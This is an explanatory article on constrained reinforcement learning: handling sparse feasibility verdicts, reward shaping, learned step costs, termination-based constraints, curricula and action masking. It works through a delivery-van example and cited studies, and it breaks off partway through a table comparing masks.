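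The data for updating the multiplier is least useful at the start of training, when nearly every episode may fail. If every episode in a batch is infeasible, each receives the same penalty λ. A baseline equal to the batch's average return cancels this penalty, so raising λ has no effect on the policy, but λ keeps growing. Suppose training on a larger problem goes through 1,000 updates without a feasible episode, with η = 1 and a budget of 0.1. λ is then 900. If the right value is 3, λ will need nearly 9,000 updates without any violations to come back down, and with a zero budget it will never come down. An upper limit on λ prevents this, provided the designer sets it above the unknown threshold. Basing the penalty on total lateness also helps, because a round that is less late then receives a smaller penalty even when every round fails.

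## Why does a verdict at the end make learning slow, and what helps?

A verdict at the end slows learning in two ways. The policy may fail so often that training never produces a feasible episode. Even when feasible episodes are common, the verdict is a single number for the whole episode, so it doesn't show which action was responsible. *SpikeCredit* (2026) describes the same two problems for sparse rewards in general, where the weak signal hampers exploration and information about the outcome has to travel back over long periods.

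### Batches without a feasible episode

A van that visits three customers in random order is on time in one round out of six. Ten customers can be visited in 3,628,800 orders, and if only one order is feasible, a random policy needs about 3.6 million rounds on average to find it.

Training programs usually compare the episodes in a batch with one another. If each episode is feasible with probability *p*, a batch of eight contains no feasible episode with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. This is 23% when *p* is 1/6 and 99% when *p* is 1/1,000. In the second case, the batch would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of containing at least one feasible episode.

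When every episode in a batch fails, subtracting the batch average cancels a flat penalty and leaves only the differences in fuel. For the three-customer van, the update then favors A-C-B and B-C-A, the late orders that use the least fuel. After A, it makes C more likely and B less likely, which can make the policy worse. Masking can help by removing some of the failing actions before the policy chooses.

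### Which action was responsible?

Suppose the van earns 1 for an on-time round and 0 for a late one, and the baseline is the average, 1/6. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient for every action in the round by the reward minus the baseline. After A-C-B, it applies −1/6 to both decisions, although starting with A was right and only the trip to C was wrong.

These errors average out, but only over many rounds. When orders are chosen at random, starting at A receives +5/6 from A-B-C and −1/6 from A-C-B, which averages to +1/3, while starting at B or C receives −1/6. In the ten-customer problem, a random policy that makes the right first stop finishes on time in only one of every 362,880 rounds on average, and that first stop is penalized in all the others.

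Many training programs use a critic, a network that predicts future reward from each state, to judge actions before the episode ends. A critic usually learns a state's value partly from its own prediction for the next state, so information about the outcome moves backwards through a chain of predictions. The hybrid car's battery charge counts only at the last of 3,605 steps, so the chain is very long and errors build up along it. Rownak and colleagues give this as a reason for training without a critic.

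The two problems can occur separately. The ten-customer van makes only nine real decisions but almost never succeeds. A hybrid-car controller that succeeds half the time has plenty of feasible drives to learn from, but any of thousands of steps might explain why a drive succeeded or failed.

### Measuring how badly an episode failed

If the checker can measure the size of the violation, failed episodes can be compared. Late rounds that start with A are late by 1 unit, those that start with B by 1.5 on average, and those that start with C by 2.5. A batch of late rounds can therefore still show that A is the best first stop, which a pass-or-fail verdict can't do.

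A graded penalty also penalizes small violations only lightly. Rownak and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty of 0.5 for any violation to the part that grows with its size. With their multiplier at its upper limit of 350, a drive that ends with the charge at 0.56 has a violation of 0.008 and receives a penalty of 350 × 0.008 + 0.5 = 3.3. If the violation is only 0.0001, the graded part shrinks to 0.035, and nearly all of the penalty comes from the fixed part.

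The designer also has to decide what to add up. If it is lateness, a round that is late by 0.1 at each of ten stops has a total of 1 and ranks above a round that is late by 2 at one stop, even though it misses ten deadlines instead of one. Lateness can also stop improving before it reaches zero. If the policy nearly always goes to C after A, and to A after B, the van is late by 1 whether it starts with A or B, so the lateness doesn't favor starting with A.

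### Potential-based shaping

A designer may know about signs of trouble that appear before the end, such as a customer the van can no longer reach in time. Adding rewards based on such signs is called reward shaping, and it can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the example of a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles. If a program earns a bonus for moving towards a goal and loses nothing for moving away, it can collect the bonus again on every lap.

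Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, the potential, and adds to the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′

F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

With γ = 1, the added rewards over an episode with states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T are

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_{T−1})] = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

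Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which no policy can change, so the best policy stays the best. With a discount factor below 1, the terms cancel in the same way. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the undiscounted case using cycles, where a program that returns to an earlier state must gain no net shaping reward from the trip. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of shaping reward changes the best policy in some task.

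For the van, let Φ be minus the number of customers that it can no longer reach on time, even by driving straight there. The van can reach all three from the depot, and it can still reach B and C after A, so Φ is 0. If it then goes to C, it can't reach B in time, and Φ drops to −1. The four trips of A-C-B therefore earn shaping rewards of 0, −1, 0 and +1. The −1 comes on the trip that caused the failure, and the +1 at the end cancels it.

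Because of this cancellation, shaping doesn't help a method that uses only the total return, such as REINFORCE in its simplest form. Shaping also makes little difference if each action is credited only with the rewards that follow it. The shaping rewards from state *s* onwards add up to −Φ(*s*), which is the same for every action in *s* and so works like a baseline. Shaping mainly helps methods with a critic, which can use the −1 immediately, before information about the late arrival has passed back from B.

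How much it helps depends on the potential. This one gives no early signal about B-A-C, because every customer is reachable until the van serves it and only the return to the depot is late. A perfect potential would mark every dead end, which requires the same knowledge as an exact mask. A poor potential can slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

Potential-based shaping can't replace a penalty, because it is designed to leave the best policy unchanged and a penalty is meant to change it. If the designer trained the van on fuel plus this shaping, A-C-B would still be better than A-B-C, because it uses 4 units of fuel instead of 7. The designer needs a penalty above 3 for lateness and can then add shaping to speed up learning. If the designer forgot to reset the potential at the end, the shaping would take 1 unit in total from A-C-B, which would act as a penalty too small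 to make the van punctual.

Ni and colleagues instead guide agents with a reward that grows as the agents approach their targets. This reward isn't a difference of potentials, so if its weight is large, agents may collect it instead of finishing the task. The paper's theorem about the best policy therefore requires a guidance weight of zero, but training from scratch without guidance makes the signal sparse again. Ni and colleagues use guidance on easier versions of the task, then drop it for the final stage, which starts from the policy already learned.

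### Learning a cost for each step

A designer who doesn't know the early signs of failure can try to learn them from labelled episodes. Chirra and colleagues give every step the label of its segment, which may be the whole episode, and train a classifier on the individual steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step is safe is

*g* / (*g* + *b*)

where *g* is how often the step occurs in safe segments and *b* how often it occurs in unsafe ones. The step costs 1 if the estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise.

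A van that starts with A is always on time if it goes to B next and always late if it goes to C next, so the method classifies both second trips correctly. Starting with A is equally common in on-time and late rounds, so the method narrowly avoids labelling it unsafe. In the ten-customer problem, the right first stop occurs in one on-time round for every 362,879 late ones, so the method would label it unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with sufficient feedback, this error can only overstate the cost. A policy that meets the budget on the learned cost therefore also meets it on the true cost, but it may be too cautious, as in the ten-customer problem, where every first stop would look unsafe.

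They tested the method on 11 simulated tasks, and in seven of these the labels covered whole episodes. In seven tasks, though not exactly the same seven, its return was at least about 80% of that from the best run of a Lagrangian method that was given the true cost. Raising the budget slightly to offset the overstated cost improved the return in one task, but too large an increase would remove the safety guarantee. In their driving simulator, an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe, so they had to label single steps instead.

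Low and colleagues instead assign blame with a network that gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the episode is acceptable. For an accepted episode the product should be close to 1, so every factor has to be close to 1. One accepted A-B-C round is therefore evidence that starting with A is harmless, even if many late rounds also start there. The blame for A-C-B then has to fall on the later trips, A to C and C to B, but the label doesn't determine how to divide it between them because they always occur together. Low and colleagues therefore describe their factors as useful substitutes for the true cost, not as a recovery of it.

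Labels at a few checkpoints help to narrow down when a violation happened. If a run is acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the first violation happened between steps 21 and 40. This assumes that later actions can't undo a violation, which is true of a missed deadline but not of a low battery charge halfway through a drive.

A third approach is to predict failure as the episode unfolds and to charge each step for the change in the prediction. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, train a network to predict an episode's cost from the steps so far. The prediction starts at zero, and a correction at the last step makes the charges add up to the actual cost. If the predictor has learned the exact failure rates of random orders, the van's trips receive these charges:

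| Order | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Trip 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A-C-B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B-A-C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cost of the mistake in B-A-C now falls on the first trip, three trips before the van is late. This calculation is potential-based shaping applied to the cost, with the prediction as the potential, so it leaves the best policy unchanged even if the predictions are poor. This holds only for undiscounted totals, because discounting gives a cost more weight when it is moved to an earlier step.

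Gelo and colleagues report roughly five times fewer violations on two simulated tasks, highway driving and a robot arm, with no statistically significant loss of return. They trained only a few policies per method, so their test could have missed a real loss. Their labels also contain more information than a verdict at the end, because a monitor stopped each unsafe episode at the first violation. The predictor learns which situations tend to come before failure, not which actions cause it. For example, it might rate hard braking as dangerous because drivers often brake hard just before a crash.

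All three methods need examples of both outcomes. If every recorded round is late, the predicted probability of failure is 1 from the first trip onwards, whatever the van does. Comparisons can still provide information in that case, because one bad segment can be safer than another. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) learns from pairs of segments labelled only with which one is safer, and uses pass-or-fail labels on whole trajectories only for calibration. In its experiments the labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so the results don't show how well the method works when people make labelling mistakes.

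### Ranking episodes by feasibility

Rownak and colleagues change how the program compares episodes. At each update, the hybrid car completes 48 drives with the current policy, and the batch average serves as the baseline, as in some methods for training language models. The difference from the baseline, rescaled, is the advantage, which determines how strongly an update encourages an action. They rescale it separately at each step because the sum of future rewards varies a lot early in a drive, when it covers thousands of steps. A single scale for the whole drive would shrink the signal at the end, where the constraint applies.

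They then adjust the advantage to account for the final charge. A feasible drive gains 0.5. Every drive loses up to 0.1 depending on its distance from the target, and an infeasible drive loses a further amount that grows with the violation. With their final settings, a drive that ends exactly on target gains 0.5, and one that ends at 0.554 loses 0.2. This difference of 0.7 is smaller than the advantages' standard deviation of 1, so fuel and other costs still matter.

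Over the last fifth of training, an average of 75.4% of drives were feasible across four runs, compared with 27.4% across three runs of a standard Lagrangian method. The average return was within 3.7% of the best possible, but feasibility was still well below the 99% target. The two methods also differ in several ways at once, including the standard method's reliance on a critic.

In tests with a single random seed, both parts of the method needed careful tuning. A multiplier limit of 350 gave 79.7% feasible drives, compared with 39.8% at a limit of 100 and 49.2% at 1,000. Raising the bonus for feasible drives from 0.5 to 1 made the policy collapse, because feasibility then dominated the comparison.

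The paper proves that feasible drives receive a higher average advantage than infeasible ones if the weight on the violation is large enough. If the smallest violation in a batch is no larger than the tolerance of 0.002, the proof requires a weight above 2. The program caps the weight at 0.1, and higher caps made the results worse. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the result, which Rownak and colleagues attribute to the penalty and the ranking together.

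They also argue that ranking helps when every drive in a batch fails, because drives with smaller violations still rank higher. That is true, and it probably mattered, since almost no drives were feasible during the first 150 updates (about 7,200 drives). But the Lagrangian penalty can also tell such drives apart, although they say it can't, because their own formula makes each drive's penalty proportional to its violation. The ranking adds a second comparison that doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. It doesn't identify which steps mattered, because every step of a drive receives the same adjustment.

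### Ending future reward after a violation

When a violation shows before the end, the program can stop counting later rewards. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", do this gradually. At each step they calculate

δ = p_max × min(violation / largest recent violation, 1)

and multiply the reward at that step, and all later rewards, by 1 − δ. If there are several constraints, the largest δ applies. A value of p_max = 1 makes the constraint hard, since the largest violations then remove all later reward. For softer constraints, they raise p_max from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

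The gradual version helps the policy learn. On a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms, ending the reward at every violation produced a policy that received no reward, because once the robot was violating a constraint, it had no signal for how to recover. The gradual version received a reward of 682.9 and exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time, while a penalty method received 593.2 and exceeded them 8% of the time.

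Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. In the van example, negative rewards make stopping early an advantage. A-C-B is late at B, on its third trip. If the reward ends there, fuel for the last two trips no longer counts, and the return rises from −4 to −2. This makes the late order even more attractive compared with A-B-C at −7. Adding 4 to the reward for each trip makes every reward zero or more. A-B-C then scores 9, and every late order scores 6.

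The program also has to be able to detect a violation early. If it could detect lateness only at the end of the round, A-C-B would lose just the last trip's reward and tie with A-B-C at 9. A larger reward per trip would break the tie, but choosing its size is the same problem as choosing the size of a penalty.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, found a less obvious form of the problem in rewards that mix positive and negative terms. Designers often subtract a small amount for using power. A violation shrinks this deduction along with the rest of the reward, and a robot that exceeds its torque limit is usually using a lot of power, so the deduction shrinks when it would otherwise be large. The violation still lowers the total reward if the remaining rewards add up to more than zero, but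 raises it if they add up to less than zero.

They reward low power use instead of penalising high use, with a term that stays between zero and a fixed maximum. A violation can then only reduce the return. In simulation, the robot spent up to ten times less time violating soft constraints than a robot trained without constraints, and it never violated a hard constraint.

Dividing by the largest recent violation causes a different problem, because large violations shrink the δ of small ones. If some stops are 100 units late, a stop that is 1 unit late gets a δ of only 0.0025 when p_max is 0.25. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where a spacecraft approaches a piece of debris and then grips it. Large violations in one phase meant that the constraint had almost no effect in the phase that needed precision.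 They split such constraints into a loose one that always applies and a strict one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale.

### Easier problems first

A curriculum starts with a version of the task where success is common and makes the task harder in stages. If the designer makes all the van's deadlines 1 unit later, three of the six orders become feasible, and with 2 units all six do. A random policy then has successes to learn from immediately.

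The curriculum can fail if the easier task has a different solution. With deadlines 1 unit later, A-C-B is on time and burns only 4 units of fuel, so the policy learns to go from A to C. When the deadlines return to normal, it has to go from A to B instead. If it now makes that choice only 1 time in 1,000, at least 99% of batches of eight will contain no feasible round, which is the problem the curriculum was meant to solve.

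A designer can reduce this danger by keeping some randomness in the policy or by reordering the stages. Ni and colleagues add the control cost last, after the agents have learned to reach the targets quickly without colliding. For the van, this would mean training on the deadlines alone and adding the fuel constraint once the van is usually on time, although the deadlines might still be too hard to meet by chance.

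### Learning from successful episodes

With demonstrations, the policy doesn't have to find a success by chance before it can learn from one. If a conventional solver can find an on-time route, training can raise the probability of each choice in that route. The policy may still do badly in situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) uses the program's own episodes as demonstrations. A good episode meets the constraint and earns more than a set reward, and a bad one breaks the constraint or earns too little. Training moves the policy towards the good episodes and away from the bad ones. The method can work with only a verdict on each episode.

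However, it needs good episodes. Hoang and colleagues prove that learning only from bad ones does not necessarily increase the reward. For the ten-customer van, ruling out eight visiting orders that run late only improves the chance of picking the feasible one from 1 in 3,628,800 to 1 in 3,628,792.

The evidence on this method is mixed. Hoang and colleagues report better results than earlier constrained methods on all six of their simulated tasks. Chirra and colleagues later tested it with verdicts alone. In one navigation task, it broke the constraint on 35% of steps, compared with 1.9% for their learned cost, even though it had a label for every episode. When it had access to the true cost, its best run broke the constraint on 0.43% of steps.

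## How does action masking work, and does it beat penalties?

All of these methods let the policy fail and then try to learn from the failures. An action mask instead prevents the policy from choosing the failing actions. The designer may already have a correct mask, such as a list of the legal moves in a game or the exact mask that allows the delivery van only A-B-C. They still have to build it into training correctly, and may wonder whether a penalty would have worked as well.

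### Masking before the softmax

To forbid an action, the program replaces the network's score for it with a very large negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The action's probability is then effectively zero, and the probabilities of the other actions stay in the same proportion to each other.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, each with a score of 1, in which the third action is forbidden. The program takes the first action and receives a return of 1. The last two rows show the resulting REINFORCE gradient for each score.

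| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (forbidden) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient without mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient with mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The gradient for each action's score is 1 minus the action's probability if it was chosen, and the negative of its probability otherwise. The forbidden action has a probability of zero, so its gradient is zero and its score doesn't change.

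Huang and Ontañón prove that this is still a correct policy gradient, even though the mask comes from outside the network. In each state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's parameters, as the policy gradient theorem requires. The update therefore improves the masked policy as it would any other policy.

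The program can also apply the softmax first, set the forbidden probabilities to zero and divide the rest by their sum. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this is equivalent to setting the forbidden scores to −10⁸ before the softmax, as long as every state has at least one allowed action, and suggests adding a "do nothing" action to guarantee one. Without an allowed action, masking after the softmax divides by zero. Masking before the softmax fails less visibly, because all the scores are −10⁸ and every forbidden action gets the same probability. A van that follows an exact mask always has an allowed action if a feasible round exists.

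Designers can use an existing implementation of masking, SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO*. It extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Maskable PPO supports discrete actions but not continuous ones.

### Using the wrong probabilities in the update

A program may choose actions with the mask but compute the gradient from the unmasked probabilities. It then applies the third row of the table instead of the fourth. To see the difference, let V be the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to the allowed actions, which is 0.75 in the example. The masked probability of an allowed action is its unmasked probability divided by V, so

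∇ log π(*a*|*s*) = ∇ log π_masked(*a*|*s*) + ∇ log V

The last term adds the return times 0.08, 0.08, −0.25 and 0.08 to the gradients of the four scores. It lowers the forbidden action's score if the return is positive and raises it if the return is negative. The van's returns are all negative, so without a baseline, every update would raise the scores of forbidden trips. If the baseline is the masked policy's average return from that state, the term averages to zero and only adds noise.

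In Huang and Ontañón's experiments with a simple strategy game, this shortcut made the policy change far more between updates than the correct gradient did. On the largest map, it took 49% of the training steps to solve the task, compared with 18% for the correct gradient. The final returns were still good, and on the smallest map they were higher, because the agents learned to cross the map for extra resources.

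*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defends the shortcut, arguing that it trains the masked and unmasked policies at the same time. But with an accurate baseline, the extra term averages to zero, so it can't steadily teach the policy to avoid forbidden actions. The paper also proposes choosing actions with the masked policy but training the unmasked one, multiplying each update by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities to correct for the mismatch. It recommends this method for most tasks, based on tests in the same strategy game.

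Doherty, Beghelli and Toni (2026), in *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing Modulation*, found that the choice between training the masked policy and the unmasked one can decide whether training works at all. Their program assigns each request in an optical network a route and a block of spectrum, and has to turn the request away if none is free. When the network is busy, only about 1% to 5% of roughly 200 actions are valid. With the standard masked gradient, their neural network, a transformer, never learned a good policy on either of two large optical networks, and turned away several times as many requests as a simple rule did. Training the unmasked policy worked, and at a blocking rate of 0.1% the trained policy supported 3% to 4% more traffic than the rule.

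This method can make updates very small because the ratio that multiplies each one is V. If the unmasked policy gives only 1% of its probability to valid actions, updates shrink a hundredfold. Doherty and colleagues therefore add a loss of −log V, which grows as V falls. They also reduce the weight of states where V is below a threshold, such as 0.05, and skip states with too few valid actions to offer a real choice. Without the reduced weights, training on one network improved at first and then collapsed.

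### Q-learning and continuous actions

Q-learning has no action probabilities to mask. It learns an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the best return available after taking action *a* in state *s*, and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

where *s*′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next actions *a*′. The mask has to apply both when the program picks an action and inside this maximum. Grams (2023), in *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning*, describes a method that takes the maximum over feasible actions only.

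The van example shows why the second mask matters. With an exact mask, the van never drives from A to C, so the estimate for that trip may stay at its initial value, say 0. If the van drives from A to B, it uses 6 more units of fuel in all, so the correct estimate for that trip is −6. The maximum over both trips is 0, which makes starting with A appear to use only 1 unit of fuel in total. The maximum over the allowed trip alone is −6, which gives the correct total of −7, or 7 units of fuel.

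A continuous action, such as a steering angle, has no list of scores to edit. If the allowed values form one interval, the program can rescale the policy's output to fit. For example, if a car may steer only between 0 and 20 degrees, an output *x* between −1 and 1 can become 10 + 10*x* degrees. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends this idea to convex sets (shapes without dents or gaps) in several dimensions. The ray mask, one of the two best methods in the paper's four benchmarks, pulls each action along a straight line towards the centre of the allowed set.

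Sets of allowed actions with gaps are harder to handle. A drone facing an obstacle can pass on either side, so its allowed directions form two separate intervals. Grams compared masking with penalties, with replacing a forbidden action by an allowed one, and with projection, which moves a forbidden action to the nearest allowed value. Only masking a discrete set of actions was effective when the policy had trained without obstacles. With obstacles present during training, the best method depended on the task.

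### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

In theory, a large enough penalty leads to the same best policy as a mask. In *VAM* (2026), a paper on training language models to play chess, an attempt ends with a fixed penalty whenever the model picks a move outside the mask. As the penalty goes to infinity, the best policy gives such moves zero probability. But a penalised policy has to try forbidden actions before it can learn to avoid them.

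A program trained with penalties also has to try forbidden actions many times. In the four-action example, if the program picks the forbidden action, gets a return of −1 and updates with a step size of 0.01, the action's probability falls only from 0.25 to 0.248, even though a single attempt proves that it is forbidden. This is why Reboul and colleagues criticise penalties for mixing definite information about what is allowed with a noisy signal about what is rewarding.

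Huang and Ontañón compared action masking with penalties in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game, using games of at most 200 steps. The agent earned a reward of 1 each time a worker collected a resource or brought one back to base. At every step, the agent had to choose a square containing one of its own units, along with an action type, a direction and other details. It usually had two units, a worker and a base. An agent picking squares at random would select a square containing one of these units about 25 times per game on a 4×4 map, but less than once per game on a 24×24 map.

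They trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps, using either a mask or one of four penalties for invalid actions. The table shows the average return over four random seeds.

| Map | No penalty | Penalty −0.01 | Penalty −0.1 | Penalty −1 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 30.3 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 10×10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 16×16 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 40 |

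The mask covered only the choice of unit and the target of an attack, so masked agents could still give impossible orders, such as moving into a wall. But the incomplete mask was enough for this task.

The penalties taught most agents to avoid invalid units. With a penalty of −0.01, agents had almost stopped selecting invalid units by the end of training on every map, but they hadn't learned to harvest on the three larger maps. An agent can avoid the penalty by selecting a valid unit and giving it nothing useful to do. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the penalty of −1 did worst because it discouraged exploration.

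Agents without a mask also took longer to find their first reward, but that explains only part of the gap. Masked agents found it within about 400 steps. On the larger maps, penalised agents took about 2,000 to 17,000 steps, which still left them nearly all of the training time to learn from it.

This is strong evidence for masks when most actions are invalid and the rules are easy to check, but weaker evidence when constraints can be checked only at the end. In the game, each invalid action could be identified immediately. With a check only at the end, the penalty would carry less information and the mask would be much harder to compute. The experiment also tested only fixed penalties, not penalties with a learned weight.

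### How invalid actions suppress valid ones

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why training without a mask goes so badly, which the proof that masking gives a correct gradient doesn't provide. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. In the corridor, trying to descend achieves nothing, so training lowers the score for that action. Because the network uses the same parameters everywhere, the score also falls at the staircase before the agent has reached it. By the time the agent gets there, it almost never tries to descend.

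The same could happen on a long delivery round. If one customer accepts deliveries only in the evening, a van that goes there in the morning has to wait and misses other deadlines. Penalties for those missed deadlines lower the score for visiting that customer in the morning, and may also lower it in the evening, when the van should go there.

Their theorem covers an action that is invalid in every state visited so far but valid in some unvisited state *s*\*. It assumes that each score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, and that all *n* actions start with equal probability. It also has two main conditions:

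- In every visited state, the invalid action is worse than the best valid one.
- The features of *s*\* overlap with those of the visited states, averaged with more weight on states where training pushes the action down harder.

After T updates, the probability of the action in *s*\* is then at most

e^(−K) / n

where K is the sum of all the reductions in its score there. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 1/43, or about 0.023. If 500 updates each lower the score by 0.01, K is 5 and the probability is at most 0.00016.

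The suppression that Zabounidis and colleagues call exponential is exponential in K, but not necessarily in the number of updates. Each reduction is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so it shrinks as the action becomes rarer. In the simplest case, where all states look alike, the probability eventually falls only in inverse proportion to the number of updates.

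An entropy bonus gives little guaranteed protection. The theorem's lower limit on the probability is

exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ)))

where β is the weight of the bonus and r_max is the largest reward. With r_max = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is e^(−10,000).

They tested the explanation in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors. To descend, a player must stand on a ladder and have killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of descending when the action was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. The probability of opening a door in MiniHack, a maze game, also fell sharply without a mask.

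Invalid actions in Craftax waste a turn but carry no penalty, so the wasted turn alone was enough to cause suppression. Under the theorem, each reduction grows with the action's disadvantage, so adding a penalty should make suppression worse. This may be another reason the penalty of −1 did so badly in µRTS, although Huang and Ontañón didn't measure suppression.

The unmasked agents did recover once they had reached enough ladders by chance. After a billion steps in Craftax, the largest network had an average return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In a simpler version of the game, the largest network did slightly better without a mask. The gap was much larger in µRTS, where agents trained for 500,000 steps and almost every square was an invalid choice. In Craftax, five to eight of the 43 actions are typically valid. Masks therefore seem to help most when valid actions are rare and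 training is short.

### Removing the mask after training

A mask may be available in a simulator but not where the policy will run. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. The agents went back to selecting empty squares, though they still did far better on the larger maps than agents trained with penalties.

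The drop happens because training never directly changes a forbidden action's score, but it lowers the scores of allowed actions that turn out badly. In the four-action example, one gradient update with a step size of 1 gives scores of 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. If the program then removes the mask, the forbidden third action has a probability of 23%, while the second and fourth have 16% each. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) makes the same point about factory schedules, where training punishes a poor valid action more than an invalid one.

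The delivery van is the extreme case because an exact mask leaves it only one allowed trip at each decision, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing. If the network's initial scores were equal and the designer removed the mask, the van would pick orders at random.

One remedy is to teach the policy the rule while the mask is still in place. Lassoued and colleagues add a loss equal to a weight times the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to invalid actions. Unlike a penalty in the reward, this loss lowers the scores of all invalid actions at once, without the program having to try them. They distinguish the factory's fixed rules, which are worth learning, from machine breakdowns, which the policy can't predict and which can be left to the mask. However, the parameters are still shared, so lowering the scores of invalid actions could also suppress valid ones again.

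Zabounidis and colleagues instead train a separate classifier for each action to predict whether it is valid in the current state. The classifiers share most of their network with the policy and learn from the true mask. An error on an action the policy would never choose does little harm, so training gives more weight to errors that would change the policy's behaviour. When the true mask is no longer available, the program forbids every action whose predicted probability of being valid is 0.5 or less.

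The table shows average returns in Craftax for three types of network.

| Training and use | Simple network | Recurrent network | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never masked | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Masked in training and use | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| Masked in training only | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Classifier added, true mask in use | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |
| Classifier added, predicted mask in use | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |

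Removing the mask did much more damage here than in µRTS. The classifier prevented the collapse, but agents that had to run without the true mask ended up only about as good as agents that had never used one (compare the last and first rows). Their advantage was avoiding the long period of suppression during training. The classifier's error weighting also mattered. With a more standard weighting, the largest network scored only 21.2 with predicted masks.

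The classifier also changed what the network learned. With a mask alone, the network's internal features stayed nearly the same whether an action was valid or not, with a correlation of about 0.8 or more. The classifier reduced that correlation to about 0.4. It also raised the largest network's return with the true mask from 45.6 to 48.8, though the other two networks showed no such gain. Doherty and colleagues explain their optical network results similarly, suggesting that the transformer needed gradients from masked actions to learn useful features.

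### Writing the mask

Someone also has to write the mask. For Craftax, Zabounidis and colleagues wrote rules for the 43 actions based on the game's code, such as which materials and tools each crafted item requires. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (Ali, Tirel and Hashim, 2025) builds its mask from a factory's constraints, including task order, workstation capacity and available resources. In both cases, the designer has to know the rules in advance and update the mask whenever the rules change.

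Some masking rules also involve judgement. The Craftax mask forbids sleeping unless the player's energy is low, solely because sleeping would otherwise waste time. In the MiniHack task, the paper lists kicking as always valid, but its mask allows kicking only next to a locked door. Such rules can speed up learning, but a mask that is too strict may remove an action that the best policy uses.

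## What can be done when the mask is too hard to compute?

Computing an exact mask for a round with deadlines is NP-hard, so designers use masks that are easier to compute but rule out only some of the trips leading to a late round. They then need a way to handle the rounds that still miss a deadline.

### Looking ahead

The simplest improvement on a local mask is to check one trip further. A one-step look-ahead mask forbids a trip if it would make the van late for any remaining stop, even if the van drove straight there next. After A, for example, the mask allows going to B but forbids going to C, because the van would then reach B too late.

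At the depot, this mask allows all three customers. It allows C because the van could then reach A on time or B on time, and the mask checks each of them separately, not whether the van can reach both. Once the van is at C, the mask forbids both remaining trips, because going to A makes B late and going to B makes A late. When a mask forbids every trip, the program has to lift it to finish the round.

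A two-step mask allows a trip only if at least one of the trips that could come next passes the one-step check. The table shows what each mask allows and how often a van that picks at random among the allowed trips finishes its round on time.

| Mask | First stop | After A | After B | After C | Chance of an on-time round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | B, C | A, C | A, B | 1/6 |
| Local | A, B, C | B, C | A, C | A, B | 1/6 |
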